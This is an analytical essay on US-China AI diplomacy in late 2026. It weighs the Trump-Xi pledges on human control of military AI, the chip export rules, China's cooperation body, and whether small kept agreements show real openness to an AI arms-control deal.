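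In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Depending on what they share, the exchange could help show whether either country is open to a deal. A country could offer general advice on testing without giving anything up, but it would be much more reluctant to share results showing what its own unreleased model could do or how its safeguards had failed.

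### Promises about human control

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

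A government that didn't want a deal could easily make this promise. Few leaders want a machine to start a war without them, and the word "major" leaves room for many smaller operations. A commander could approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds and still count as "involved". Part of the promise was also not new, since Xi and President Biden had already endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024.

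Two experts had made more specific proposals in September. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American perspective by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, but they made separate proposals, not a joint framework. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes both sets of proposals.

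Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and health care, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, he argues, the two governments could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

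Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals, and an academic cannot commit a government to anything. The proposals are more useful as a source of better questions for each government to ask the other. If American officials asked China to agree to Jiang's definition in writing, a Chinese government that wanted to keep its options open would find that harder than repeating that humans should be in control. The same would be true of the Pentagon if China asked.

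### American signals to Beijing

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips. Exporters now need licences to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule, which took effect on the day the leaders met, was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures.

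Beijing could reasonably see the rule as hostile, but it is ambiguous evidence of whether Washington wants a treaty. An American government that wanted to win the race would restrict chips, but so might one that wanted an agreement, either to have something to offer later or to make a limit on compute easier to enforce. Offering to relax the controls in exchange for inspections would be much more informative. Trump has suggested that China might buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only once they are no longer the most advanced, so this would concede little. He also said before the trip that he did not want to "insult China", and American media reported that he had put off tougher limits. That restraint caused him some trouble, since his own Treasury secretary was complaining about the delay, but Trump could end it at any time.

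Trump's words may be more revealing than the chip rule. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Friendly statements are weak evidence because almost everyone has a reason to make them, but a government that wants to look cooperative has less reason to make an unfriendly one. Suppose 30 per cent of willing governments and 70 per cent of unwilling ones would say what Trump said. A Chinese official who had put the chance that the United States was willing to make a deal at 20 per cent should then lower it to about 10. Trump may have been speaking to American voters and companies, and he also said that "we have to watch" the technology. But if he later wanted a treaty, he would have to explain the change to people who had heard him reject one.

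### Chinese signals to Washington

Xi's public position is friendlier to a treaty. In Shenzhen he urged China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China is behind in AI, so it would gain from slowing the United States whether or not it would accept limits itself. The same statement from Washington would be stronger evidence of openness to a deal, because the United States could lose its lead.

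The World AI Cooperation Organization is a somewhat stronger signal, since China has put effort and reputation into it. It shows that Beijing wants to influence the rules. But a government might also found such a body to gain influence without limiting its own companies, and some Western observers regard it as a counterweight to the United States and Europe. China would give better evidence that it is open to a deal if it used the organisation to accept a burdensome obligation, such as reporting its own companies' largest training runs to the other members or letting foreign experts examine a Chinese model before its release.

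China's conduct over chips is hard to interpret as well. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of NVIDIA's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China is trying to make its own. Domestic production would reduce China's dependence on the United States, which any Chinese government might want after several years of export controls. It would also remove one of the few ways outsiders have to check a Chinese declaration of compute.

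American and Chinese interest in a deal may not last. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him readier to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right about Trump, American interest could disappear once China caught up. Chinese interest could also fade, since a country that calls for limits while it is behind may stop wanting them once it is ahead. An agreement would therefore need obligations that are hard to abandon later, such as inspectors already in place, as well as evidence of goodwill at the start.

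### Whether easy agreements help

Several people recommend starting with agreements both governments could easily accept. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that measures on AI in nuclear forces may have more potential than other agreements on AI or nuclear forces. Traditional arms control is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. On trade, the consultant George Chen said in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that choosing something relatively easy could build mutual trust.

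Signing an agreement that any government would sign is weak evidence that a rival is open to a deal, but keeping the agreement can be stronger evidence. Suppose that a willing government keeps 95 per cent of its small promises and an unwilling one keeps 80 per cent. If the estimated chance that a rival is willing starts at 20 per cent, one kept promise raises it only to about 23 per cent. Eight in a row would raise it to about 50 per cent, if each was a separate test. A government preparing to cheat on something larger might keep all eight on purpose, so the promises have to include some that are inconvenient to keep.

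Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Another statement about human control would be very little evidence that either government is open to a deal. A written definition of an AI incident would be better evidence, because each government would have to name things its own systems might do and promise to report them.
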